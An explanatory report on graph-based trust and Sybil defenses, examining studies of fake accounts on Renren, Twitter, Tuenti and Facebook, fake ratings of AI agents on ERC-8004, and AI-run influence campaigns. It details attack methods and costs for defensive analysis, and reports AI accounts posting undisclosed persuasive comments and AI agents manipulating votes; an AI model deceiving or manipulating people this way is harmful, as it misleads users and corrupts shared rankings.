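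The evidence therefore supports trust propagation as a defense against crude link farms. Resets to known good sources remove the score that every page would otherwise get automatically, which these farms exploit, and the AltaVista test shows that this reduces spam at the top of a ranking. Trust propagation does not stop bought links, which Google fights with penalties and classifiers, or worthless pages on trusted sites, which required new measures of quality. Even against link farms, it is not the only defense. The search consultant Marie Haynes, summarizing the judge's opinion, lists a separate spam score among the data that Google stores for each page, along with its quality and its popularity with users. Google has not published a test that removes one defense at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much spam each one stops.

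AI-written sites put new strain on that division of labor. In February 2025, Kim said that people still complained about the quality of pages and that AI was making it worse. This was an engineer's impression, without figures, and it doesn't show how many AI-written pages reach the top results. But it is plausible, because a language model can write an article for far less than 50 cents, and the result reads better than hurried work by an underpaid student.

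Easily produced text weakens some defenses more than others. A classifier that judges a page's quality by its content has to handle text designed to look like good writing, and a reader who can't see that an article is wrong may stay on the page as long as they would on a correct one. A new site earns no trust from articles alone, however many it publishes. The danger comes from sites that already have trust, including expired domains, which a new owner can now fill with plausible articles in an afternoon. A honey pot, which offers useful material so that honest people will link to it, is also easier to build now because the material no longer has to be copied from somewhere else.

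## Do real social networks have the shape these algorithms assume?

The proofs behind SybilRank, SumUp and similar systems make four assumptions about the network:

- Attackers have few attack edges.
- The honest region is fast mixing, so a random walk spreads evenly through it within about log n steps.
- Honest people form a single community.
- The seeds are honest, and attack edges do not cluster around them.

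Real networks violate all four assumptions, but some violations matter more than others. Slow mixing and separate communities mostly harm honest people who are far from the seeds, and a service can reduce that harm. But if attackers can easily get thousands of attack edges, the bounds no longer offer any protection.

### How quickly trust spreads

Early designers assumed that social networks are fast mixing. In *Measuring the mixing time of social graphs*, Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010) tested several networks and found that they take much longer to mix than expected. They used two methods. First, they calculated the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of step probabilities, a number between 0 and 1 that governs how quickly the influence of a walk's starting point fades. At 0.9, that influence halves about every seven steps, and at 0.99 about every 69. Second, they sampled starting points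 and calculated how long a walk must be before its probabilities nearly settle. Cao and colleagues note that the reason for the slow mixing is unclear. The mixing time may still be proportional to log n, with a large multiplier, or it may grow faster than log n.

A walk mixes slowly when few links connect one part of a network to the rest. Suppose a million people form two equal communities, and each person has 100 friends, one of whom is in the other community. If all the seeds are in the first community, the second holds 17% of the trust after 20 rounds of SybilRank, so its average member has a fifth as much trust as the average member of the first. The second community's share would rise to 43% after 100 rounds and eventually to half. These shares would be the same if the second community consisted of Sybils.

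### Honest people who look like Sybils

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) showed that several defenses share this weakness. It compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and SybilInfer, which uses random walks to estimate the probability that each account is honest. On an artificial network of two communities with 256 accounts each, all four ranked the seed's community first but agreed very little on the order within either community. The same thing happened in a Facebook network of 514 graduate students and in a network of astrophysicists who had written papers together. An off-the-shelf algorithm for finding communities caught Sybils about as well as the specialized defenses.

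To isolate the effect of communities, the researchers began with 512 honest accounts that formed a single community. They swapped links, a few at a time, until only five joined one half to the other. Each account kept the same number of friends. They attached 256 Sybils to each version of the network through 40 attack edges and measured the AUC, the chance that a defense would rank a random honest account above a random Sybil. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. As the two halves separated, the AUC of all four defenses fell to nearly 0.5.

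The same trend held across eight real networks, where AUC tended to be lower when community structure was stronger (correlation −0.81). These networks were small, with at most 14,845 accounts, and differed in other ways too, but the artificial test suggests that community structure caused the lower AUC.

The number of attack edges, e_A, is an incomplete measure of an attack because their position also matters. In the network of graduate students, Viswanath and colleagues kept the number of attack edges fixed but let the attacker place them among the accounts closest to the seed. The AUC dropped well below 0.5, which means Sybils usually outranked honest people.

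A service can deal with separate communities by placing seeds in each, as SybilRank does. Cao and colleagues simulated a core community and four others with few links to it. SybilRank, EigenTrust and a community-finding algorithm all became more accurate when the researchers spread the 50 seeds over the five communities instead of putting them all in the core.

The researchers who tried SybilRank at Tuenti, a Spanish social network, also measured how quickly trust would spread inside its 25 largest communities. Random walks from randomly chosen users needed a mean of under 100 steps in most communities to come close to their final distribution. Walks from known Sybils took much longer, a difference that SybilRank relies on. But SybilRank had caught these Sybils, so they were probably poorly connected.

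Staff can find honest seeds fairly easily by inspecting a hundred accounts by hand, but keeping attackers away from those seeds is harder. When Cao and colleagues simulated an attacker with 200 attack edges close to a seed, every defense they tested became less accurate, though SybilRank lost the least accuracy. Inspection can confirm that a seed is a real person, but it can't establish that the person or their friends will turn down a stranger's request later. A service can make its seeds harder to target by keeping them secret and changing them often.

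### Attack edges on Renren

The assumption of few attack edges was least accurate on Renren, then the largest social network in China, with 120 million users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied 667,723 Sybils that Renren had caught between 2008 and February 2011. Friendships on Renren were mutual, so a Sybil needed an honest person's consent for every attack edge.

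About 80% of the Sybils had no Sybil friends. The others formed 7,094 separate groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members. The largest group had 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 attack edges, or about 155 per Sybil. Every group had more attack edges than internal links.

Most links between Sybils seem to have been accidental. Operators used software, including one program that cost $37, to find popular accounts and send them friend requests. A Sybil that collects many friends becomes popular itself, so the software sometimes sends it a request, and Sybils accept nearly every request. The links between Sybils also appeared at random points in each Sybil's history, whereas operators who linked their own accounts on purpose would probably have done so first.

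In a sample of 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 ordinary users on Renren, people accepted 26% of the Sybils' friend requests and 79% of the ordinary users'. But an operator loses almost nothing when a request is refused. At a 26% acceptance rate, a Sybil needs about 600 requests to get 155 friends, and a program that sends 40 an hour can do that in 15 hours. Operators also improved their chances by using attractive photographs and approaching people who already had many friends.

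A cap of one vote per attack edge would stop none of this. It would allow the largest group up to 9.8 million votes on a post, but the group has only 63,541 accounts with one vote each. The cap would limit the group only once its Sybils outnumbered its attack edges, and each Sybil could bring in another 154 accounts before that happened. SybilLimit's bound of about ten Sybils per attack edge is looser still and would allow almost 100 million Sybils. The group probably belonged to many operators, but an operator with a tenth of its accounts could still have outvoted almost any story on Digg, where stories rarely got more than 4,000 votes.

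Yang and colleagues conclude that existing defenses would fail because they look for tight clusters of Sybils, but that is only part of the problem. Cao and colleagues reply that their method, like several others, needs attack edges to be scarce and is not very sensitive to how Sybils connect to one another. Under SumUp, a lone Sybil with one honest friend gets at most one vote, just as it would in a cluster behind the same attack edge. The 155 honest friends defeat these systems, because a random walk treats a Sybil with those friends exactly as it would treat a person with the same friends.

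The way Renren found the Sybils may also exaggerate how scattered they were. About 100,000 of them came from a detector that Yang and colleagues built, which looks for accounts whose friends don't know one another, so it could easily miss a dense cluster. But Renren had found the other 560,000 by earlier methods, so this bias can't explain the whole result.

The detector combined three signals: how few of an account's friends were linked to each other, how fast the account sent friend requests, and how many of those requests people accepted. With fixed thresholds, it caught 98.7% of the Sybils in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the ordinary users. A trust graph lacks the last two signals because it records who accepted a request, but not who refused one or how many requests were sent.

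### Follow-backs on Twitter

On Twitter, now X, attackers could get attack edges by following people and waiting for them to follow back. *SybilFrame* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2012 study by Ghosh and colleagues, which found that a small fraction of users supplied most of the attack edges. Ghosh and colleagues called them social capitalists, real people who want a larger audience and so follow back anyone who follows them. Other users follow strangers back out of courtesy or curiosity.

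Gao and colleagues found much the same in a Twitter network of about 20 million accounts. They classed as Sybils the roughly 145,000 accounts that Twitter had suspended. These had 18.4 million attack edges, or about 127 each, and half of the Sybils had no links to other Sybils. Around 90% of honest accounts had no attack edges, while 3% of honest accounts had 90% of all attack edges.

SybilRank was of little use on this network. The researchers compared it with their own system, SybilFrame, which first estimates from each account's local links whether it is a Sybil and then adjusts that estimate using the account's neighbors. Of the 1,000 accounts that SybilFrame ranked as most suspicious, 552 were Sybils. That was 35 times as many as SybilRank found, so SybilRank's top 1,000 contained only about 16. A random 1,000 would have contained about eight. Twitter had missed some Sybils, so all these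 figures are somewhat too low, but that can hardly explain SybilRank's result.

Personalized PageRank is partly protected against social capitalists because it divides an account's trust among all the accounts it follows. Suppose a social capitalist has 50 times the average trust and follows 100,000 accounts. With ε = 0.15, each follow carries 0.0004 units of trust, a twentieth of what a follow carries from an account with average trust and 100 links. SumUp would let each of those 100,000 follows carry a whole vote.

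The direction of links raises a separate problem for SybilRank. Mohaisen, Tran and colleagues point out in *On the Mixing Time of Directed Social Graphs and Security Implications* that researchers often test defenses on undirected versions of directed networks, which may change the mixing time. According to Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues in *Íntegro*, directed networks generally mix much faster. If the whole network mixes within a few steps, trust reaches the Sybils almost as soon as it reaches honest accounts, so stopping early doesn't help SybilRank. Personalized PageRank doesn't have to stop early, so it can still run on a network of follows.

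### SybilRank at Tuenti

The best evidence for trust propagation comes from Tuenti, an invitation-only social network that had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships in August 2011. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the whole network. Staff inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all of them were fake. Farther up the list, they checked 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000.

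Almost all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the user-reported accounts that Tuenti's staff investigated were fake. The researchers estimated that staff would need 570 hours to find about 180,000 fakes using SybilRank's list, compared with 10,300 hours using reports.

The 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest made up less than 2% of Tuenti's network. Among the lowest 50,000, four in five had no more than ten friends, while the average user had about 250. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues explain that fakes with many real users as friends can rank high. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what fraction SybilRank caught.

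A list that is 90% correct is very useful to a service that wants to delete fakes, even if the list is incomplete. If the service wants to weight likes by trust instead, the fakes ranked higher matter more, because their likes would count.

### A second trial

Boshmaf and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti again in February 2014, alongside their own system, Íntegro. This time, only 43% of the 20,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, compared with 95% of Íntegro's.

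Íntegro tries to identify the honest accounts at the ends of attack edges. A program learns from past friend requests which kinds of users accept requests from fake accounts, using details such as their gender, number of friends and time since their last update. Íntegro then gives every link of a likely victim a lower weight, so less trust flows through that person to their friends. The rest works much like SybilRank. The predictions don't need to be very good. At Tuenti, the program had an AUC of 0.76, meaning it gave a random victim a higher risk than a random non-victim 76% of the time.

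Predictions based on victims' behavior are harder to evade than predictions based on the behavior of fake accounts, because an attacker controls only the fake accounts. But this approach penalizes sociable people and reduces the trust their honest friends receive through them.

Two changes help explain why SybilRank did so much worse in the second trial than in 2011. Before the 2011 trial, the researchers removed links from accounts with more than 800 friends, some of which were fakes that had befriended many users. The 2011 trial also included dormant accounts, whereas the second covered only accounts in daily use. Many of the fakes that were easy to catch in 2011 may therefore have been abandoned and doing no harm.

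In the second trial, SybilRank's list had clusters of fakes well above the bottom. One cluster, more than 600,000 places up, was made up of fakes with over 300 friends each, including one with 539. Íntegro put far fewer fakes that high because its program had identified most of their victims.

The figures for both trials come from people who had designed one of the systems, and each share was estimated from a sample of about 100 accounts. Sampling error could plausibly shift a share by ten percentage points, but a gap of 52 points is far too large to be chance. However, in simulations on a sample of Facebook accounts, Íntegro, like the other system, ranked accounts badly when fakes had befriended the seeds or people close to them.

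### Facebook's use of refusals

Facebook's researchers took the idea of unequal links further. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, introduced SybilEdge, which judges new accounts by the people they send requests to and by how those people respond. For each request, it updates the odds that the sender is fake:

New odds = old odds × (r_S/r_B) × (a_S/a_B)

Here r_S and r_B are the chances that a fake account and a real account would choose this person, and a_S and a_B are the chances that the person would give this response to a fake account and to a real one. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, so the odds that a new account is fake start at 1 to 19. The account sends a request to Chloe, whom fake and real accounts are equally likely to choose, and who accepts 80% of requests from real accounts but only 10% from fakes. If she accepts, the odds fall by a factor of eight,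 and the chance that the account is fake drops to 0.7%. If she refuses, the odds rise by a factor of 4.5, and the chance rises to 19%. Farid accepts everyone, so his response doesn't change the odds, and collecting friends like him doesn't help a fake account look real.

Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of friend requests from across Facebook, then tested it on accounts that joined the following week. For accounts that had sent more than 15 requests, its AUC was 0.91. They also compared it with older methods, including SybilRank, on a network of about a million users in one country. The best older method reached an AUC of at most 0.77 and did no better than chance on accounts with more than 45 requests. The fake accounts in that group had often befriended people who accept almost anyone, so SybilRank tended to rank them above real users with few friends.

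The comparison put SybilRank at a disadvantage because its designers did not intend it for week-old accounts. Both trials at Tuenti excluded recent accounts because real new users, like fake ones, have few friends. SybilEdge also had far more information. It requires labels showing whether most existing users are real or fake, and these came from Facebook's other detection systems. The test used the same systems to decide which new accounts were fake, so the AUC partly measures agreement with them.

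SybilEdge is an alternative to trust propagation. No trust flows from a seed, and a service needs good labels to use it. It shows that friend requests contain useful information even where the usual trust graph does not. Breuer and colleagues found that more than a third of Facebook's users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept one kind of account, real or fake, as the other. But a new account's overall refusal rate, which had clearly separated Sybils from real users on Renren, was a weaker signal on Facebook, with an AUC generally below 0.7. One likely reason is that Facebook already blocked most fakes within minutes of sign-up, leaving the more convincing ones.

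### Bulk fakes and patient ones

Tuenti's invitation-only sign-up probably explains some of the difference in results. Every fake there began with a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake, so Tuenti had few of the isolated Sybils that were common on Renren. The type of link could also explain why Tuenti and Twitter differed, since a friendship needs two people's consent and a follow needs only one. But it doesn't explain the results for Renren, which also required consent and whose Sybils had even more attack edges than Twitter's.

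A larger part of the explanation is that the studies looked at different kinds of fakes:

| Network | Fakes examined | Their links |
|---|---|---|
| Renren, 2008–2011 | Largest connected group of the Sybils Renren caught | About 155 honest friends each |
| Twitter, published 2015 | Accounts that Twitter suspended | About 127 links to honest accounts each |
| Tuenti, 2011 | SybilRank's lowest 50,000 accounts, almost all fake | At most ten friends for 80% of them |
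| Tuenti, 2014 | A cluster of fakes high in SybilRank's list | More than 300 friends each |

SybilRank suspects accounts with weak ties to the rest of the network, and the first Tuenti trial measured how many of those suspects were fake. The Renren and Twitter studies began with fakes that the companies had caught by other means, and many of those fakes had put effort into making friends. A single network can contain both kinds of fake, as Tuenti's did in 2014.

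An operator's goal determines which kind of fake account is worth making. Someone who sells likes needs accounts that exist and can click, so a mass-produced account with ten friends is enough. Someone who wants people to see a fake account's posts needs that account to have friends or followers. Renren's Sybils mostly spread advertisements, so their operators had good reason to collect friends.

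Friend lists may also exaggerate how much people trust one another. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (Zhong and Sastry, 2017) reports that networks of people who actually interact are much sparser than networks of declared friends. Viswanath and colleagues suggest using such activity to remove weak links, including links to Sybils. This would remove attack edges that came from a careless click, but a sparser network may also mix more slowly and leave more of the honest users untrusted.

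If Tuenti had weighted likes by trust, the two kinds of fakes would have had very different influence. After a long random walk, an account's trust is proportional to its number of friends, so a thousand bulk fakes with ten friends each would count for about as much as 40 average users, or less if the walk stopped early. A thousand fakes with 300 friends each would count for about as much as 1,200 average users.

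## How do attackers get into a trust graph, and what do language models change?

Collecting hundreds of real friends is only one way to attack a trust graph. Each of the known attacks breaks a different assumption behind the defenses:

| Attack | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Befriending strangers | Honest people seldom link to accounts they don't know |
| Linking close to a seed | Attack edges fall at random |
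| Buying or hijacking trusted accounts | Whoever earned an account's trust still controls it |
| Earning trust, then spending it | Past behavior predicts future behavior |
| False accusations | Complaints come from honest people |
| Starting again under a new name | A bad record follows the offender |

### Befriending strangers

In the classic 2011 experiment, reported in *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 fake accounts on Facebook for eight weeks from a single machine. The accounts posted random quotations and befriended one another so that none looked friendless. They then sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, at 25 a day per account, and 19% accepted.

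Next, the accounts sent requests to the friends of the people who had accepted. Of these 3,517 users, 55% accepted, and the rate rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%. Each attack edge therefore makes the next one easier to gain. An operator needs about five requests to get a random stranger to accept, but fewer than two for a friend of a friend.

The accounts ended up with 2,897 friends from these requests, or about 28 each. Facebook blocked only 20 of them, all after users reported them as spam. In a pilot study, where the accounts neither posted nor befriended one another, it had blocked 14 out of 15. These figures are fifteen years old, and by 2020 Facebook was blocking most fakes within minutes of sign-up, so a repeat of the study would probably lose more accounts early on.

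Later defenses added information about users' behavior to the graph. *Thank You For Being A Friend* (Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues, 2017) simulated attacks on three of them: Íntegro, SybilFrame and VoteTrust. VoteTrust counts an accepted friend request as a vote for the sender and a refusal as a vote against, and gives more weight to votes from people who have received more trust from the seeds. The simulations used a Facebook network of 4,039 accounts and acceptance rates from the socialbot experiment, which started at 20% for strangers and rose to 70% with enough mutual friends.

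VoteTrust reliably caught Sybils that sent all their friend requests at random. The researchers then had each Sybil send requests to strangers only until one accepted, and then to that person's friends. None of the three systems could reliably detect these Sybils. VoteTrust did best, with an AUC above 0.8, but a cutoff strict enough to catch every Sybil would also have flagged about 30% of honest users. With acceptance rates of only 10% to 50%, such a cutoff would still have flagged about 10% of honest users.

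Íntegro's ranking has a weakness because it divides each account's trust by the total weight of its links, and links from likely victims have low weights. A Sybil whose friends are all likely victims receives little trust, but Íntegro divides that trust by a small number, so the Sybil's rank barely drops. A feed that weighted likes by the undivided trust would keep the benefit of the low weights.

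Koll and colleagues lacked the data to train the classifiers in Íntegro and SybilFrame, so their results for both systems depend on error rates taken from the systems' designers. SybilFrame's classifier missed 80% of attack edges. When the researchers assumed a classifier that missed only 10%, SybilFrame separated Sybils from honest users almost perfectly.

### Linking close to a seed

Under personalized PageRank, the value of an attack edge depends heavily on which account it comes from. Suppose a network of a million accounts has one seed, every account has 100 links, and ε is 0.15. The seed holds at least 15% of all trust, which is 150,000 times the average score, so one link from the seed to a closed group of Sybils is worth at least 150,000 links from average accounts. An attacker can also gain a lot by winning over one of the seed's friends instead, because a link from a friend is worth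 at least 1,275 links from average accounts.

With 100 seeds, a link from any one of them is still worth at least 1,500 average links, but the guaranteed value of a link from a seed's friend drops to about 13 average links. Spreading trust over many seeds thus protects against attackers who can get a link from a seed's friend but not from a seed, though it also gives the service more seeds to guard.

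This helps explain why simulated attackers who clustered their links around a seed did so much damage, and why SybilRank, which spreads trust more evenly, held up best. Koll and colleagues did not aim their Sybils at seeds, but moving from friend to friend would also be a good way to approach a seed whose identity had leaked.

If each reader is their own seed, the attacker has to get close to every reader separately. That makes a mass campaign more work but does little to protect one journalist the attacker has targeted.

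### Buying or hijacking trusted accounts

An operator who takes over an existing account gets its connections without having to request them. Boshmaf and colleagues describe Koobface, malicious software that hijacked social network accounts and used them to post a provocative message with a link. The link led to a page that asked visitors to install a video plugin, which was really Koobface. The message came from somebody the readers knew, so the attack spread through real friendships. Boshmaf and colleagues point out that the operator must first infect many computers by other means.

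Buying an account avoids that step. ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents that launched in January 2026, makes such sales simple. It represents each agent's identity as a token that its owner can transfer, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Reviews refer to that identity, so a buyer acquires the agent's reputation along with its name.

Trust propagation can't detect a change of owner, though under personalized PageRank the limit of about 1/ε on a captured account's gain still applies.

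### Betrayal, false accusations and new names

An operator can also run an account honestly until people trust it, then use it to promote something false. The account loses trust slowly, because the people who followed it for its good posts must notice the change and unfollow it. DSybil cuts trust faster and AgentValve caps the money at risk, but both rely on victims recognizing that they have been cheated.

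Punishing bad behavior in turn invites false accusations, because fake accounts can also report other users. Facebook caught socialbots through users' reports, which Boshmaf and colleagues call an essential but potentially dangerous part of its defenses.

ERC-8004, an extreme example, accepts almost any number as a rating, including negative ones, and its built-in summary is a plain average. Xiong and colleagues found that the most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. A system that passes on only positive trust prevents this attack, but it can record a betrayal only by removing links.

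An operator whose account has a bad record can abandon it and open another. Koll and colleagues describe a variant in which some Sybils act as scouts, finding out who accepts strangers and collecting many refusals. Fresh accounts then approach only the people who accepted, so these accounts look clean to any system that counts refusals.

When trust starts from seed accounts, a new account has none, so an operator gains nothing by switching to one unless a penalty has pushed the old account below a newcomer's level. Because operators can always open a new account, no penalty can hurt them more than starting again would. A service can make starting again harder by requiring newcomers to wait or pay, but this also burdens honest newcomers.

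### What an attack costs

The cost of getting in through attack edges is roughly

Cost = number of attack edges needed × price of each

The algorithm determines how many edges the attacker needs. Their price depends on how readily people accept requests, how long fake accounts survive, and what accounts and labor cost.

To match the flood warning's 200 likes, the seller of counterfeit pills needed about 200 attack edges under SumUp and about 3,500 when personalized PageRank weighted the likes. For a rough price, Boshmaf and colleagues report that socialbots sold for up to $29 each in 2011. If such a bot made 28 friends, as theirs did, each attack edge would cost about a dollar. Now suppose the price falls tenfold:

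| Defense | Attack edges needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $0.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumUp | 200 | $200 | $20 |
| Likes weighted by personalized PageRank | 3,500 | $3,500 | $350 |

If overtaking the warning brings the seller $500, attacking personalized PageRank loses $3,000 at the old price and makes $150 at the new one. The seller now has a reason to attack, even though the theorem that bounds the Sybils' trust still holds.

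Attacking SumUp already cost too little, and at the new price SumUp adds very little protection. Koll and colleagues cite prices of $0.02 to $0.10 for a fake account with no particular connections. On a site that only counts likes, 200 such accounts would cost $4 to $20.

A service could try to make attacks as difficult as before by making each attack edge carry a tenth as much trust. Under personalized PageRank, it would have to raise the reset probability ε from 0.15 to about 0.64. Only 13% of walks would then follow at least two links before resetting, so little trust would get beyond the seeds' immediate friends.

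The formula assumes the operator uses each attack edge once, but a fake account keeps its friends until the service removes it or they leave. If the seller can use the same edges to promote ten advertisements, each promotion costs a tenth as much at the same price per edge. Removing fake accounts quickly can therefore matter as much as making it hard for them to gain friends.

The price also rises as an attack grows, because people who accept everyone are the cheapest to win over, and an operator who runs out of them must turn to more careful people. A very large attack is therefore more expensive than one would estimate from the table.

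### When a review costs less than a cent

Fake ratings are easy to post under ERC-8004 because a reviewer needs no links to anyone. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operator can rate the agent without having used it, and an owner can get around the ban by opening another wallet. The registry's specification warns that averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks, but leaves the defense to whoever uses the ratings.

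Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains from the registry's launch to May 13, 2026. They traced the first money each reviewer's wallet received back to its source, and flagged reviewers who shared a source as Sybils.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
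| Rated agents whose score included flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no other valid ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money suggests that reviewers are not independent, but some of the flagged reviewers may be, because a company that sets up wallets for its customers could leave the same trail. Other evidence also suggests that few of the ratings reflect real use. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a reference to a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of transfer that buyers normally use to pay agents in digital dollars.

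The flagged ratings mostly gave scores to agents that would otherwise have had none. For agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. So the flagged reviewers were not all inflating the scores of the agents they rated. Some gave similar scores with the same labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like automated bulk reviewing than a campaign for one product.

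Xiong and colleagues also calculated what a deliberate attack would take. Suppose a site rejects ratings above 100. To raise the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker must add

k = n × (τ − m)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost 2.7 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of that one rating.

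Replacing the average with the median would limit the effect of a single rating, since an attacker would have to supply about half of all ratings. But even 1,552 ratings, enough to match the most-rated agent's total, would cost only about $4 at Base's prices. Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for instance by weighting reviews by settled payments. Anduin and AgentValve use payments as links for a similar reason.

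Language models hardly matter here. A rating is a number with a couple of labels, and a simple script can submit thousands.

### Where language models could save an attacker money

The socialbots of 2011 did not need to hold a conversation either. Where people accept strangers who post random quotations, better writing can save an operator only a limited amount of money, because most of the cost is in opening accounts and keeping them open. Language models should matter more where people link only to accounts they have talked to for a while. Operators used to need staff to answer messages, remember earlier conversations and be pleasant for months. Software can now do that work for many accounts at once.

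One promising repair is to build the trust graph from real interactions instead of friend lists. Such a graph is harder to enter because each link requires effort from both sides. That protection weakens if a language model supplies the attacker's share of the effort, since only the honest person then has to put in any.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what such operators might do. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision, and can work across several platforms. Swarms could map a social network, find receptive communities and win followers there with tailored messages. They could also test many approaches and copy whichever worked best.

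Each of these abilities would make attack edges easier to create. Memory helps an account maintain friendships, mapping reduces wasted requests, and varied behavior helps accounts avoid detectors that look for copied posts. But the essay is mainly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional and give no figure for how much easier it becomes to gain a follower or friend.

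Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of its content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could help overcome the limits of cost and speed on such human-run operations.

They also foresee that platforms flooded with AI posts may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would favor celebrities over ordinary people. A trust ranking with a few famous seeds could have the same effect.

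Some evidence comes from actual deployments, though none of it gives a price per link. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency websites. They found the accounts by looking for the model's refusals in posts, so the study caught careless operators. The accounts also formed a dense cluster, the pattern that trust graphs handle best.

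Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to measuring how AI accounts earn trust. From late 2024, their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, without disclosing that AI wrote them, in a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. In a draft they decided not to publish after protests, the researchers reported that these comments changed minds three to six times as often as those of ordinary users. That suggests a language model can earn a good reputation through conversation alone. But a reader who rewards one comment has not agreed to a lasting link, and the forum exists to reward persuasion.

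Researchers could directly measure how much a language model lowers the cost of an attack edge by repeating the socialbot experiment with two groups of accounts, one using a language model and one posting random quotations. They would then compare the groups' acceptance rates, survival and running costs.

### Bots on X and Digg in 2026

On August 27, 2026, X announced it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. X said 200 of them had posted in a way that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy, according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. The posts blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, and some included AI-generated cartoons.

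OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had already described what appears to be the same campaign. According to the report, the operators used ChatGPT to write comments and edit images, which a set of probably fake accounts posted on X alongside links to real news stories.

Almost nobody seems to have seen them. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

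Renée DiResta, who used to study such campaigns at Stanford, warns against treating effort as impact. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections. They had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. Campaigns were already failing to find an audience before language models were widely available. ChatGPT gave the operators of the data center campaign text and pictures but not followers, and that campaign seems to have failed in the same way.

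That doesn't show that AI-run accounts generally fail. Linvill's search could find only suspended X accounts that had used one particular hashtag, so it would miss any that had quietly built up a following. X did not disclose how many people the 200 accounts reached or what the other 199,800 were doing. Personalized PageRank would have given no trust to accounts without followers, but X's existing defenses had already stopped the ones Linvill found.

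Digg, the news site whose old votes were used to test SumUp, fared much worse. It reopened to the public in January 2026 and went offline two months later, as 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* reports. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), the company blames an "unprecedented bot problem". As soon as the beta launched, its staff saw spammers saying that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The spammers wanted the place Digg had built up in the web's trust graph over two decades, and an account on the site was an easy way to benefit from it.

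Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts using its own tools and outside vendors (Chowdhry, *Digg*), but that wasn't enough. According to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell said that sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts undermined the site's voting. He also said that Digg had failed to win a place among established platforms, so bots were not its only problem.

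This is first-hand evidence that automated accounts can make a site's votes useless to the people running it. The number of bans doesn't show how many votes were fake, or how many of the bots used language models instead of ordinary scripts. Ranking by trust might have helped, but less than it would have on the old Digg, where users had spent years following one another. On the new site, the spammers arrived before honest users had made many of the links that such a ranking depends on.

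## Which live services rank content by trust, and with what results?

Few services rank content by trust, and those that do are small. The best documented is Tournesol, a website where volunteers pick two YouTube videos at a time and say which one they would recommend more widely, and how strongly. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, also called Solidago, that turns these comparisons into a ranking. The system has run on the site since September 2023. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons, covering 35,000 videos.

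### Who gets a vote on Tournesol

Tournesol's seeds are people with an email address on a domain that the site considers hard to abuse. A World Health Organization address qualifies, but a Proton Mail address does not, because anyone can create several. Each seed gets a trust score of 1, the maximum.

Everyone else needs existing users to vouch for them. For each person they vouch for, a user passes on

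0.8 × own trust / (5 + number of people vouched for)

The 5 represents an imaginary account, called the sink, that every user automatically vouches for and that passes nothing on. Without it, a seed's second vouch would halve the value of the first, from 0.8 to 0.4, so users would have a reason to vouch for as few people as possible. With the sink, the value falls only from 0.133 to 0.114. Solidago adds up the trust a user receives from several people and caps the total at 1. To reach that maximum, a newcomer would need vouches from eight seeds who vouch for nobody else.

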